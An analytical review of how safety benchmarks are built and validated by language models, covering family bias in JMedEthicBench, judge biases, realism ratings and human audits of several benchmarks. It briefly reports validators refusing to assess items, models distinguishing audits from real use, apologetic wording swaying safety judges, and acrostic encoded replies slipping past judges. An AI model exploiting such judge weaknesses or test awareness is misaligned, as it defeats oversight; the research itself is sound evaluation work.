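Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether their safety benchmark, *JMedEthicBench*, favours the model families that helped build it. The benchmark tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, such as a request for ways to demand advance payment from uninsured foreign patients and withhold treatment until they pay.

Models from five families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) wrote 3,350 harmful questions based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Five other models from the same families were then given the questions, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused. Models from four of these families turned the questions into conversations that start innocently and escalate. The final test has 2,345 three-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini scored every reply from 1 to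 10, where 10 is safest.

The filter used the models' refusals, rather than their judgments of harm, as evidence that a question was harmful, and refusal is also what the benchmark measures. If a question is harmful but four of the five models answer it, the filter drops it, even though it exposes a serious failure in most of the families. This is close to selecting items by the outcome being measured, so there is good reason to expect scores that are too high, at least for the five families.

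Liu and colleagues examined this in an appendix by comparing 15 models from the filtering families with Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2, whose developers had no part in building the test.

| Family | Models tested | Average safety score | Difference from the three outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 | +2.63 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 | +2.57 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 | +0.10 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 | −0.52 |
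| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 | −0.55 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 | – |

The 15 models from the filtering families averaged about 7.3, or 1.1 points more than the outside models. A rank test found no significant difference ($p = 0.30$), but a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the models, gave a 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 to 2.11 points, which just excludes zero. With only three outside models, the rank test had little chance of detecting a difference. For a significant result at the 5% level, the filtering-family model would have had to score higher in at least 40 of the 45 possible pairings with an outside model.

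Liu and colleagues argue that a general filtering advantage should have lifted all five families above the outside models, but only Claude and GPT were clearly higher. The other eight models averaged 5.96, slightly below the outside models' 6.17. But a family can have an advantage and still score low. Suppose Gemini's models would have scored 5.2 on a neutral set of questions. A filter that raised them to 5.66 would still leave them below the outside models. Leaving out the two highest-scoring families also lowers the average, whatever the reason for their scores. The comparison can't separate a filtering advantage from real differences in safety, because no one knows what each family would have scored without the filter.

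The team also looked at Claude Sonnet 4, the only model version that both filtered questions and took the test. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36, which the team takes as evidence against an advantage. But Opus 4.1 is newer and more capable, so it might have led by more on a neutral test. The family average also implies that the third Claude model, 3.5 Haiku, scored about 8.0, a point below Sonnet 4. Comparing models within a family can't detect an advantage that the whole family shares.

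### Conversations from a model's own family

In a separate check in the appendix, Liu and colleagues tested whether models score differently on conversations that their own family's model wrote. For each of Claude, Gemini and Qwen, they sampled 300 conversations written by the family's own model and 300 written by other families' models. They subtracted each model's average score and each conversation's average score to remove differences in the models' safety and the conversations' difficulty. After this adjustment, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on their own family's conversations ($p < 0.001$). The differences for Gemini (−0.05) and Qwen (−0.09) could be due to chance.

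The team interprets this as the opposite of a family advantage and calls Claude's top ranking a conservative estimate. This comparison is better than the one between families, but Claude's result has another possible explanation. Claude models score close to the maximum on most conversations. Suppose they score 9 on every conversation, while the average model scores 6 on those written by other families and 7 on those written by Claude. Claude's lead would shrink from 3 points to 2, which would appear as a 1-point disadvantage. The −1.11 could therefore mean only that the Claude-written conversations were easier for the other models.

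Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's and GPT's high scores are more consistent with real safety than with familiarity, but acknowledge that they can't rule out a remaining filtering effect, because the models that filtered the questions share a training history with the models tested. They recommend validating questions with people or fully independent models. Their conclusion is plausible, since only a very large bias could explain Claude's and GPT's lead of more than 2.5 points. However, the evidence is too weak to exclude a bias of half a point, which would be enough to change the order of the other three families and the outside models.

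The team should already have the data to investigate further. It could follow the method of Burkert and colleagues and rescore every model on only the conversations where at least two of the four families other than Claude had refused the original question. If Claude's lead shrank on these, the filter probably favoured Claude.

Neither method would detect a bias that all families share. The filter removed 1,415 questions, or 42% of the candidates. Some were presumably harmless, but suppose half were harmful, and that every model would score 2 points lower on conversations built from those than on conversations built from the questions that passed. The filter would then have dropped 27% of the harmful questions and raised every model's score by about half a point, including those of Grok, GLM and Kimi. The gaps between families would stay the same. Medical professionals reviewed the test conversations,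 but these all came from questions that had passed the filter. To find a shared bias, reviewers would need to judge a sample of the rejected questions and then run the target models on the harmful ones.

### Giving each job to a different developer

A common remedy is to have one developer's models write the items, another's filter them and a third's score the answers. SafePyramid does part of this by never letting a model check policies it wrote. Dividing the work this way stops a model from approving its own mistakes or grading its own answers, and keeps any one family from gaining all three kinds of advantage. In the translation experiment, Claude's bias was −0.55 when it did both jobs but −0.09 when it only wrote the texts.

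Giving jobs such as writing items and scoring answers to models from different developers mostly spreads the family advantage across those developers. If developers A, B and C each do one job and all of their models take the test, each may gain a little over developer D, whose models had no part in building it. The gains may differ, because scoring may matter more than writing. Using only developers whose models will not be tested would avoid this, but that is hard when the builder wants to use the best models and also test them.

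Developer names are also an imperfect guide to which models are related. Yuan and colleagues used DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. In the medical benchmark, the II-Medical models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3, but Liu and colleagues group them with other medical models rather than with the Qwen family. A builder who used Qwen for one step in making a benchmark and then tested II-Medical as an unrelated model would be using models from different developers but the same family.

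Builders can instead have every family write an equal share of the items and score each model only on items from other families. *DynamicMCPBench* includes a leaderboard of this kind. This method removes the direct advantage of being tested on items from one's own family, but each model takes a slightly different test, so the builder has to adjust for difficulty. In the two-developer example, the model from A would score 70% and the model from B 75%, which reverses their true order. With many writers, the distortion would usually be much smaller.

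None of these arrangements removes the errors that models from different developers share. Removing those errors requires some labels that come from outside the models. In *SemVerBench*, two software implementations of the version rules determine every correct answer, and some of the items come from official test suites. Safety benchmarks can do something similar when a program can detect the harm, such as a leaked password, but a person usually has to decide whether a reply to a patient is unethical.

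## Tests of model judges on safety material

Models can replace human validators only if they label safety material much as people do. Several studies have compared models' verdicts with human labels to find where they differ. Most of these studies test judges, which assess replies, so they are only indirect evidence about validators, which assess benchmark items. A model could mislabel an evasive reply and still correctly label the request that prompted it as harmful.

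### Changing the context or the policy

The closest evidence on validators comes from Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They mostly asked models to classify a user's request, not a reply, as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and compared the verdicts with professional annotators' labels. They tested ten general-purpose models and three specialised safety classifiers.

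One experiment tested whether explaining unfamiliar terms helps models judge prompts. It used 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, roughly when the models' training data ended. The models saw each prompt alone, with an explanation of the unfamiliar term, or with an irrelevant explanation from another item. The correct explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, and the irrelevant one did little harm. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of local terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models already knew the terms. Giving a validator context it lacks therefore often helps, but not always. GPT-OSS gained 0.09 on the English prompts, while Qwen3 got slightly worse.

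Changing the policy worked much less well. Under one variant, every mention of self-harm was safe and all sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help with self-harm. To follow these policies on the multilingual prompts, the models needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only 5% on average. Even if every change was correct, they missed about two thirds of the required changes. Removing the policy changed accuracy by at most about two points, which suggests that the models mostly apply a standard they learned in training, whatever policy the prompt contains.

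The models can follow an unfamiliar policy when it doesn't conflict with that standard. Most of them classified every item correctly under an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. The exceptions were the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya, which misclassified 15% to 45% of the items that were truly dangerous but had nothing to do with sport.

Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety from the instructions, but kept the definitions the same. The models adapted to the two changed policies more than twice as well as before, though still imperfectly. Benchmark builders can easily try this change, since it only requires rewording the validator's prompt.

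An agreement filter could badly distort a benchmark when the builder's policy is unusual. Suppose a builder has 1,000 valid items, and the policy gives 150 of them a different label from the usual one. If the validators all follow the policy on the same 50 of those 150 and make no other errors, the filter drops the other 100. The items that test what is distinctive about the policy then fall from 15% of the benchmark to less than 6% (50 of 900).

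A majority vote sets the labels in SafePyramid, so the same habit would put wrong labels into the answer key instead of removing items. The middle level may be the most vulnerable, because its exceptions reverse verdicts that would otherwise seem obvious. The hardest level uses invented terms that hide the familiar safety categories, much as the numbered classes did, and this might make the validators follow the policy more closely.

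### Wording that looks safe

Phrases that tend to accompany safe replies also affect models' judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts. In one test, they paired each response with a copy that opened with an apology, as if refusing, but was otherwise identical. In another, the copy had the same meaning but longer wording. They asked the judges which version was safer, and the right answer was always a tie.

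The table shows how often a judge preferred the altered copy minus how often it preferred the original, in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology added | Longer wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −5 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 |

Adding an apology to a response had a very large effect on most judges. Longer wording had a smaller effect and usually counted against the response. Both effects shrank in a more realistic test, where the judges compared responses from two different models. In that test, adding an apology to one model's responses changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons. Longer wording changed it by at most about 2 points.

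The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and on fewer than 60% of the self-harm pairs. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably more resistant to the added phrases. A judge can agree with people partly because the safe responses in a sample contain apologies, and then fail on a sample where the safe responses don't. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also built a panel of three models with opposite biases. It was much more robust than most single judges, but apologies still affected it.

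These judges are all from 2024 or earlier. The study is about replies, so it applies most directly to validators when the item contains a reply, as SafePyramid's conversations do. A chatbot turn that apologises and then breaks a rule is a useful test case, but a panel might mislabel it.

### The same judges on different material

A judge that does well on one sample of safety material may do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on responses from four open models. The paper gives the number of responses as both 6,442 and 6,642, and its breakdown adds up to the larger figure.

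The judges averaged about 57% accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy depended on which model had written the response. When the models received plain harmful requests, one judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Accuracy also varied by subject and, more visibly, from one request to another.

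The 57% figure is based on responses that people labelled after a fifth judge had flagged them as harmful. This sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. Most of the sample was therefore one model's false alarms, and other judges that make similar mistakes will do badly on it. This makes the figure a poor estimate of the judges' accuracy on ordinary transcripts, but good evidence that their mistakes overlap. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

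*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a more reliable test set, ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that the judges assessed most accurately and raises their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also favours items that models can judge easily. If subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence, as the paper suggests, the smaller set will contain less of it, and a model that readily writes propaganda will look safer. The researchers also published 971 of the hardest cases as a separate dataset so that others can study the judges' errors.

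### Separating the prompts from the scorer

When two safety benchmarks disagree about a model, the cause could be their prompts or their scorers. A scorer here is a judge model with its instructions and the cut-off that turns its rating into a verdict. To separate the effects of prompts and scorers, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, had 13 open models answer the prompts from five harm benchmarks, then ran every benchmark's scorer on every response.

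The choice of scorer and the choice of prompts both have a large effect on a model's unsafe rate. The rate's median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompts changed. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, but the difference was only borderline significant ($p = 0.05$), so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

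Much of the scorer's effect comes from its instructions and cut-offs rather than the judge model. Three of the five scorers use GPT-4o mini, yet they rated about 45%, 35% and 29% of the same responses to prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, one of the benchmarks, as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, which uses an older model and counts almost any answer as unsafe, gave 97%. For a benchmark builder, changing the validator model may therefore matter less than changing its instructions.

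Disagreement among scorers also varied with how the prompts were selected. Unsafe rates varied by 19.7 points across scorers on HarmEval, which kept prompts that an older classifier had rated as highly toxic, but by only 10.7 points on StrongREJECT, which chose prompts with specific, verifiable answers. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but screening for toxic wording could plausibly favour requests that sound terrible and are hard to classify.

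Disagreement was concentrated in certain subjects. For fraud, the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. A typical disputed prompt asked how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers counted any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others required usable instructions. If validators split over the same subjects, which this study didn't test, an agreement filter would remove more privacy and politics items than fraud items. This would unintentionally make an overall score depend more on fraud.

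### One borderline item and three validators

Several of these faults can remove the same valid item, as in this invented example. A hospital runs a chatbot for its nurses, and the chatbot's instructions state that every user is a verified member of staff. The user asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a 45 kg adult and the amount above which to call the poisons service. The builder's policy lets clinicians have this information, so the item is labelled safe to answer, and a refusal counts as a failure.

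Three models validate the item, and the filter keeps it if at least two approve the label. Normally models A and B would approve the label, and model C would reject it because it rates the question as ambiguous.

| What happens | Model A | Model B | Model C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | Approves | Approves | Rejects | Kept |
| Model A refuses to assess the item | No verdict | Approves | Rejects | Dropped |
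| Model B applies a fixed rule | Approves | Rejects | Rejects | Dropped |
| The validators don't see the chatbot's instructions | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Dropped |

In the refusal case, model A declines to judge the label because the text mentions overdose, and the filter counts the missing verdict as a vote against. GPT-5.5's refusals on SafePyramid showed that this is a realistic risk.

Model B applies a fixed rule that treats any question about dangerous doses as a request for self-harm information, even though it was given the exception for clinicians. Based on Alloula and colleagues' policy experiment, we would expect this fault.

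Missing context is the hardest fault to notice. If the builder's script sends only the user's last message, all three models receive only an anonymous question about how much paracetamol is dangerous, and "unsafe" is a reasonable answer. The models agree perfectly, and more capable ones would probably give the same answer.

In a companion item, the same question comes from an anonymous user who has just mentioned wanting to die, and the correct label is that the chatbot should withhold the figure and offer help. If all three models would normally approve this item, it survives each of these faults, because two models still approve if one refuses, and the other two faults push the models towards the correct label. The benchmark would therefore keep this item but lose the one where caution is wrong, which favours target models that refuse too much.

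### Whether stronger models will help

Stronger models should make some of these errors less often because they handle slang and medical content better. In most of the families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, the larger model's judgments matched people's more often than the smaller model's did. But the larger models weren't consistently less affected by an apology. Alloula and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between a judge's accuracy and how readily it follows a changed policy. More safety training might even make a model more likely to keep applying its usual standard.

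The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so today's best models could behave differently. But a panel of the strongest models may add little over a single model, because more accurate models make more similar errors.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a more recent test on a different task, gives reason for caution. Models had to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On the final 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models on general tests, but they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the models tested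 were within two standard deviations of chance.

The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models and barely separates the best of them from chance. The human figure also applies only to fairly clear cases, because Baig and colleagues kept preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence and that had a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Before the discussions and this selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In effect, the benchmark filters pairs by agreement among human validators, so the comparison provides little evidence about pairs on which experts disagree.

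However, the models' errors look partly systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs the models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question. Validators could similarly approve items because they closely match the instructions for writing them, even if the items are poor tests.

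### Agreement about realism

Benchmark builders also ask models whether scenarios are realistic, but there is little direct comparison with people's judgments. The best available comparison is in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which covers the risks of AI agents at work. On a five-point scale, workers rated the scenarios' plausibility at 4.03 on average, and Gemini 3 Flash rated it at 4.81. The model also gave higher ratings than workers for how closely a scenario fitted the job (4.60 against 3.94), but slightly lower ratings for usefulness (3.38 against 3.70). The model rated all 8,356 scenarios and workers could review only some of them, so part of the gap may come from which scenarios the workers reviewed. The averages also don't show whether workers and the model would have rejected the same scenarios.

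High ratings from models are common. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used three models to rate 144 scenarios on a three-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B rated 97% of them very realistic, Claude Sonnet 4 rated 88% very realistic, and no model rated any scenario very unrealistic. As in the grammar experiment, near-total approval is little evidence of whether the scenarios were good, though they may well have been, as the researchers' own reading suggested.

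People seem somewhat harder to satisfy. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants rated 100 alignment scenarios that had already passed a human review for realism. Their ratings averaged 4.10 out of 5 for overall realism and 3.86 for plausibility. The researchers attribute the lower figure to scenarios that deliberately put the model under unusual pressure. Such scenarios can be good tests even though few users would ever create them.

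The choice of judge also affects the scores. *MirrorBench* (2026), which isn't about safety, had GPT-4o imitate human users and asked several models how human the imitation was. On one measure, the scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 across judges, and GPT-4o gave its own imitation the highest score.

Models are far more likely to judge a test unrealistic when they compare it with a real conversation. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a model one transcript from an automated safety audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. It picked the audit as the real one only 4.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the auditing model real system prompts, tools and code raised the figure to 32.8%. A scenario can therefore be plausible and still be easy to recognise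 as a test.

These comparisons have weaknesses too. *Measuring eval awareness* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 rated a test transcript as more realistic when they saw it second. There is better reason to trust judges that have first been checked against people. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* did this for its audit scores and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human annotations. But both models scored near chance on research proposals, so a builder can't infer a model's reliability on one kind of judgement from its results on another.

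A realism screen could also remove the most important safety items. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that better-written prompts did little to make whole audits look real, because the scenarios were harmful and the conversations were unnaturally structured. If validators treat harmful content as a sign that a scenario is artificial, a strict realism cut-off will tend to drop the most harmful scenarios, even well-written ones.

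## What people found when they re-checked model-screened benchmarks

If model validators make the same kinds of mistakes as model judges, people who re-check a finished benchmark should find some of those mistakes. Several teams have published such checks on safety material, and they found few errors in simple safe/unsafe labels but many more in detailed ones. None reported what people found among the items the models rejected.

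### Good scores, different answers

The oldest case is a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, with about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics such as power-seeking and the desire to survive. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. The human-written and model-written questions cover the same topics, so a model should answer both sets similarly.

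In 2024, a research team compared how models answered human-written and model-written questions. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. That was the widest gap. The average gap across the 16 topics was 23 points for Haiku and 14 points for GPT-3.5.

Yet GPT-4o mini, the team's validator, rated the model-written questions higher on average. It scored one question at a time, so it could not detect differences between the two sets as a whole. The researchers also had trouble guessing who had written the questions when they read them at random. But a simple classifier, using a numerical summary of each question's content, could tell the two sets apart 99% of the time.

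The team also found that the answer keys for two whole topics, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, were inverted, which may partly explain the 88%. If they calculated that figure with an inverted key, the correct figure is 12% and the gap is 13 points instead of 63. It is unclear from their write-up whether they fixed the key first. Despite spot checks in 2022, the published dataset contained the inverted keys, as well as answer options that ended in "(CORRECT)" or "(PICK THIS)", items with no question, and questions that appeared ten or more times.

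GPT-4o mini may also have missed the inverted keys. Its instructions were to give a mislabelled question 3 out of 10. If it had done so throughout both topics, and all the topics were the same size, the other 14 would have had to average about 8.8 for the overall average to be 8.1. That is possible, but more likely it missed many of the wrong labels, unless the team had already corrected them.

When the team had a newer model, from 2024, write new questions, the gap between these and the human-written ones shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only when they also steered the model towards the subjects that the human writers had chosen. The small gap doesn't show that a better generator is enough on its own. The team left those instructions out when they made their final dataset because they wanted more variety.

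The team used limit testing to check that a question could draw out both good and bad answers. The results depended heavily on the instructions. For some topics, an automatically optimised prompt moved the most extreme score a model could reach by up to 35 points, so a question could fail because the prompt was weak. Questions about self-awareness often failed because the answer that showed no self-awareness tended to claim a human experience, such as loving spicy food, and models would not choose it even when asked to. The team did not report checking the new questions it had set aside for scoring below its quality cut-off of 7.

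### Simple labels and detailed labels

The most complete audit covers every item in *ATBench*, a benchmark for guard models, which watch AI agents for unsafe behaviour. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 records of agents using software tools. A guard model must decide whether the agent in each record acted safely. If the agent acted unsafely, the guard model must also identify the source of the risk (from 8 categories), what the agent did wrong (from 14) and the resulting harm (from 10).

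Automatic rules first removed records with malformed tool calls. A model then checked whether each remaining record was plausible and whether its labels matched the agent's behaviour. Finally, five of the authors, all graduate students who research agent safety, checked all 1,000 records. Two reviewers assessed each record independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

The reviewers changed the safe/unsafe verdict on only 5 records, 4 of them from unsafe to safe. But they corrected 165 detailed labels across 129 of the 497 unsafe records, so the model filter had approved at least one wrong detailed label in about a quarter of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the filter removes many obvious errors but can't guarantee that the detailed labels are correct.

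One likely reason for the difference is that the generator had instructions to write either a safe or an unsafe record, so the verdict was hard to get wrong. The detailed categories are also more numerous and sometimes overlap.

Even the audited labels are less certain than these figures make them look, because the reviewers could see the labels they were checking, and people often accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, and Li and colleagues compared the students' labels with the audited ones.

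| Detailed label | Changed in the audit | Independent choices that differed from the audited label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| What the agent did wrong | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Resulting harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The reviewers changed a label only if the record did not support it, whereas the students may sometimes have picked another defensible category. Still, the students disagreed with a third of the labels for what the agent did wrong, even after the audit had corrected them. The comparison did not cover the safe/unsafe verdict, so the 0.5% error rate for that verdict may also be too low.

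ATBench's filter also seems to have kept records that models find hard. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the safe/unsafe verdict on only 76.4% of the records. An agreement filter that asked models to label each record independently would probably have removed many of the records they got wrong. ATBench's filter instead showed the model a label and asked whether it fit the record, which is an easier test to pass. Such a filter should wrongly reject fewer records but wrongly accept more, and the 165 corrections are consistent with this.

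### When the models agree and when they split

A builder with little time for human checks might send people only the cases on which models disagree. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. The benchmark takes existing records of agents at work and cuts each one off at a risky decision. The target model then writes the agent's next thought and action.

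Claude Opus 4.6 created more items by editing the records to change one aspect of the risk, such as whether a person could still stop the action. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 itself, voted on each edit and kept 650 of 916. Claude also wrote counterparts that added or removed a safe way to do the task, and the same panel kept 428 of 590.

People reviewed drafts at three stages. Six researchers reviewed 45 early prototypes, eight reviewers a wider set of scenarios, and three reviewers 15 complete ones. They found that an edit sometimes changed several aspects of the risk at once, or meant the agent's earlier steps no longer made sense. The team used these findings to improve its instructions to the models. Because these were checks of drafts, they don't measure the error rate of the released items.

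The main human check tested the models used as judges, not those used as validators. Three people labelled each of 84 agent actions as safe or unsafe without seeing the models' verdicts. Shang and colleagues then compared the final human labels with the majority verdict of five judges.

| Judges' vote | Actions | Majority verdict matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 38 | 37 (97%) |
| Split | 46 | 29 (63%) |
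| All | 84 | 66 (79%) |

The team deliberately sampled many difficult cases, so the overall 79% is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy across the benchmark. If the judges were unanimous on 80% of all actions, for example, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of about 90%.

The result for unanimous votes is encouraging, because other panels have been unanimously wrong much more often. But with only 38 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%. The judges also received an explanation of each scenario's risk that models had written when they built the benchmark. If an explanation was wrong, all five judges would probably follow it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about validators, which have to decide whether the scenario and its explanation are sound.

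During the check, the annotators also happened to find four scenarios in which the user's request was too unclear for them to settle on a defensible label, even though the scenarios had been through several rounds of model review. The team removed these and other items with malformed or underspecified requests, which reduced the benchmark from 1,289 items to 1,249.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, made disagreement part of their labelling procedure. Their benchmark, C-SafeQA, has 37,660 records in Chinese, each with a risky query and a chatbot's response. One of its uses is to test safety judges. In that use, each labelled record is a test item, and the models that supply the labels act as validators.

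Three models first label every response as safe, unsafe or disputed. What happens next depends on how far they agree.

| First three labels | Provisional label | Share that experts check |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | The shared label | 20% |
| Two the same | A fourth model decides | 40% |
| All different | A fourth model decides | 80% |

Three safety experts label the sampled records without seeing the models' labels, then discuss any disagreement. Their decision replaces the models' label. The remaining records keep the models' label.

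After this process, 465 records were still disputed. Yang and colleagues left them out when they calculated how often each chatbot was unsafe, but kept them in the published dataset, whereas an agreement filter would have deleted them.

Because the records are available, we can check how much the disputed ones matter. They have little effect on the overall unsafe rate, which is 19.0% without them and would be between 18.8% and 20.0% with them, depending on their correct labels. But 365 of the 465 disputed records come from two of the 21 methods the team used to disguise risky queries, and both involve encoded text. When the query asked for an encoded answer, the unsafe rate was 9.7% without the disputed records, but it could be anywhere from 8.7% to 18.7% with them. A filter that removes about 1% of a benchmark can therefore leave one kind of risk very poorly measured.

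Yang and colleagues warn that their procedure can miss systematic errors that the provisional judges share. If the first three models all gave the same wrong label to 500 records, the experts would see about 100 of them in the 20% sample, and the other 400 would keep the wrong label. The sample could show how common such errors are, but the paper doesn't report how many labels the experts changed in each group. The audit probably improved the labels, but outsiders can't tell from it how accurate they were before or after.

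The benchmark's own results show that shared errors are a realistic concern. One of the disguises requires the chatbot to write lines whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. Seven specialised safety judges, none of which had helped to label the data, each caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe responses of this kind, so a majority vote would have called most of them safe. The labelling procedure did mark these responses as unsafe, but the models it used could miss other kinds of unsafe response.

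### A favourable check of retained scenarios

People who checked a sample of scenarios from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found little to object to. The benchmark tests whether agents stay within their authority when a simulated user pressures them. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and GPT-5.4 used them as examples to generate 100 more of each kind. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the candidates for quality. An automatic procedure then removed those with serious faults and selected 60 of each kind, balancing quality scores against variety.

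Two students with a background in AI independently rated 160 of the 960 selected scenarios. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on whether its risk label was correct, whether it was realistic and whether its tools suited the task. A rating passed if all three scores were at least 3 ("acceptable"). Of the 320 ratings, 307 (95.9%) passed.

The students agreed on whether to pass a scenario in 147 of the 160 cases (91.9%), which is no better than chance. They gave 13 failing ratings in total, and each time the other student passed the same scenario. Two people who each failed a few scenarios at random would agree about as often.

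The students never both failed the same scenario, which may mean that clearly bad scenarios are rare. If the 160 scenarios were a random sample, the share that both students would fail is probably below 2%. But the students may instead have been unable to recognise bad scenarios reliably, in which case a high pass rate is weak evidence that the scenarios are good. Giving them a few scenarios with known faults would have helped to decide between these explanations.

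The sample was not random either, because Jia and colleagues took ten scenarios of each kind according to their order after filtering. If that order followed the quality scores, the students saw the scenarios that the model had scored highest.

A second check covered the model judge that decides whether an agent behaved safely. Pairs of annotators labelled 160 complete interactions and agreed with each other on 80% of them. The judge's labels matched individual annotators' labels at about the same rate, 78%. When both annotators agreed, the judge's label matched theirs 85% of the time.

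### What the audits leave out

The table compares the human checks that bear most directly on each benchmark's items or labels.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Who checked | Main finding | Rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 questions, re-examined in 2024 | Published questions, partly by reading examples | Outside researchers | Inverted keys, leaked answers and large gaps between human- and model-written sets | The 2024 team saved its own rejects but reported no check |
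| ATBench, Li and colleagues | All 1,000 released records | Five authors | 5 verdicts and 165 detailed labels changed | Not part of the audit |
| AURA-Eval, Shang and colleagues | Drafts, and 84 agent actions for the safety verdict | Researchers and six annotators | Judges matched people on 37 of 38 unanimous votes and 29 of 46 split ones | Votes stored, no human check reported |
| C-SafeQA, Yang and colleagues | 20%, 40% or 80% of records, depending on agreement | Three safety experts | Number of corrections not reported | Disputed records kept in the dataset |
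| ForesightSafety-SAGE, Jia and colleagues | 160 of 960 selected scenarios | Two students | 307 of 320 ratings were passes | Not sampled |

Like the expert review of SafePyramid, these audits mostly checked for false acceptance. Two hypothetical filters, each keeping 650 of 1,000 candidates, show how much false rejection even a full audit of the kept items can miss. Suppose the target model behaves safely on 90% of the valid items a filter keeps and 60% of the valid items it rejects.

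| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 650 | 650 |
| Valid items among those kept | 637 | 637 |
| Result of a full audit of the kept items | 98% valid | 98% valid |
| Valid items among the 350 rejected | 3 | 263 |
| Target's safe rate on the kept valid items | 90% | 90% |
| Target's safe rate on all valid items | 89.9% | 81.2% |

The audit gives the same excellent result for both filters, which differ only in the items they reject. Filter A does almost no harm, but filter B discards 29% of the valid items and makes the target look almost 9 points safer than it is.

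For real benchmarks, the number of rejected candidates limits how many valid ones the screening could have discarded. The AURA-Eval panel rejected 266 of 916 edited records. If every record it kept was valid, it could have discarded between 0% and 29% of the valid ones. Under the same assumption, the upper limit for ForesightSafety-SAGE, which dropped 640 of 1,600 generated candidates, is 40%. It probably rejected some valid candidates, because the procedure kept 60 of each kind even if more than 60 were good.

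Such losses could change the score in AURA-Eval, because how often models acted unsafely depended on the type of edit. When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, models acted unsafely in an average of 60% of cases if the edit weakened human oversight, and 38% if it made the action itself more harmful. If the panel wrongly rejected more of the oversight edits than of the others, the benchmark's overall unsafe rate would be too low.

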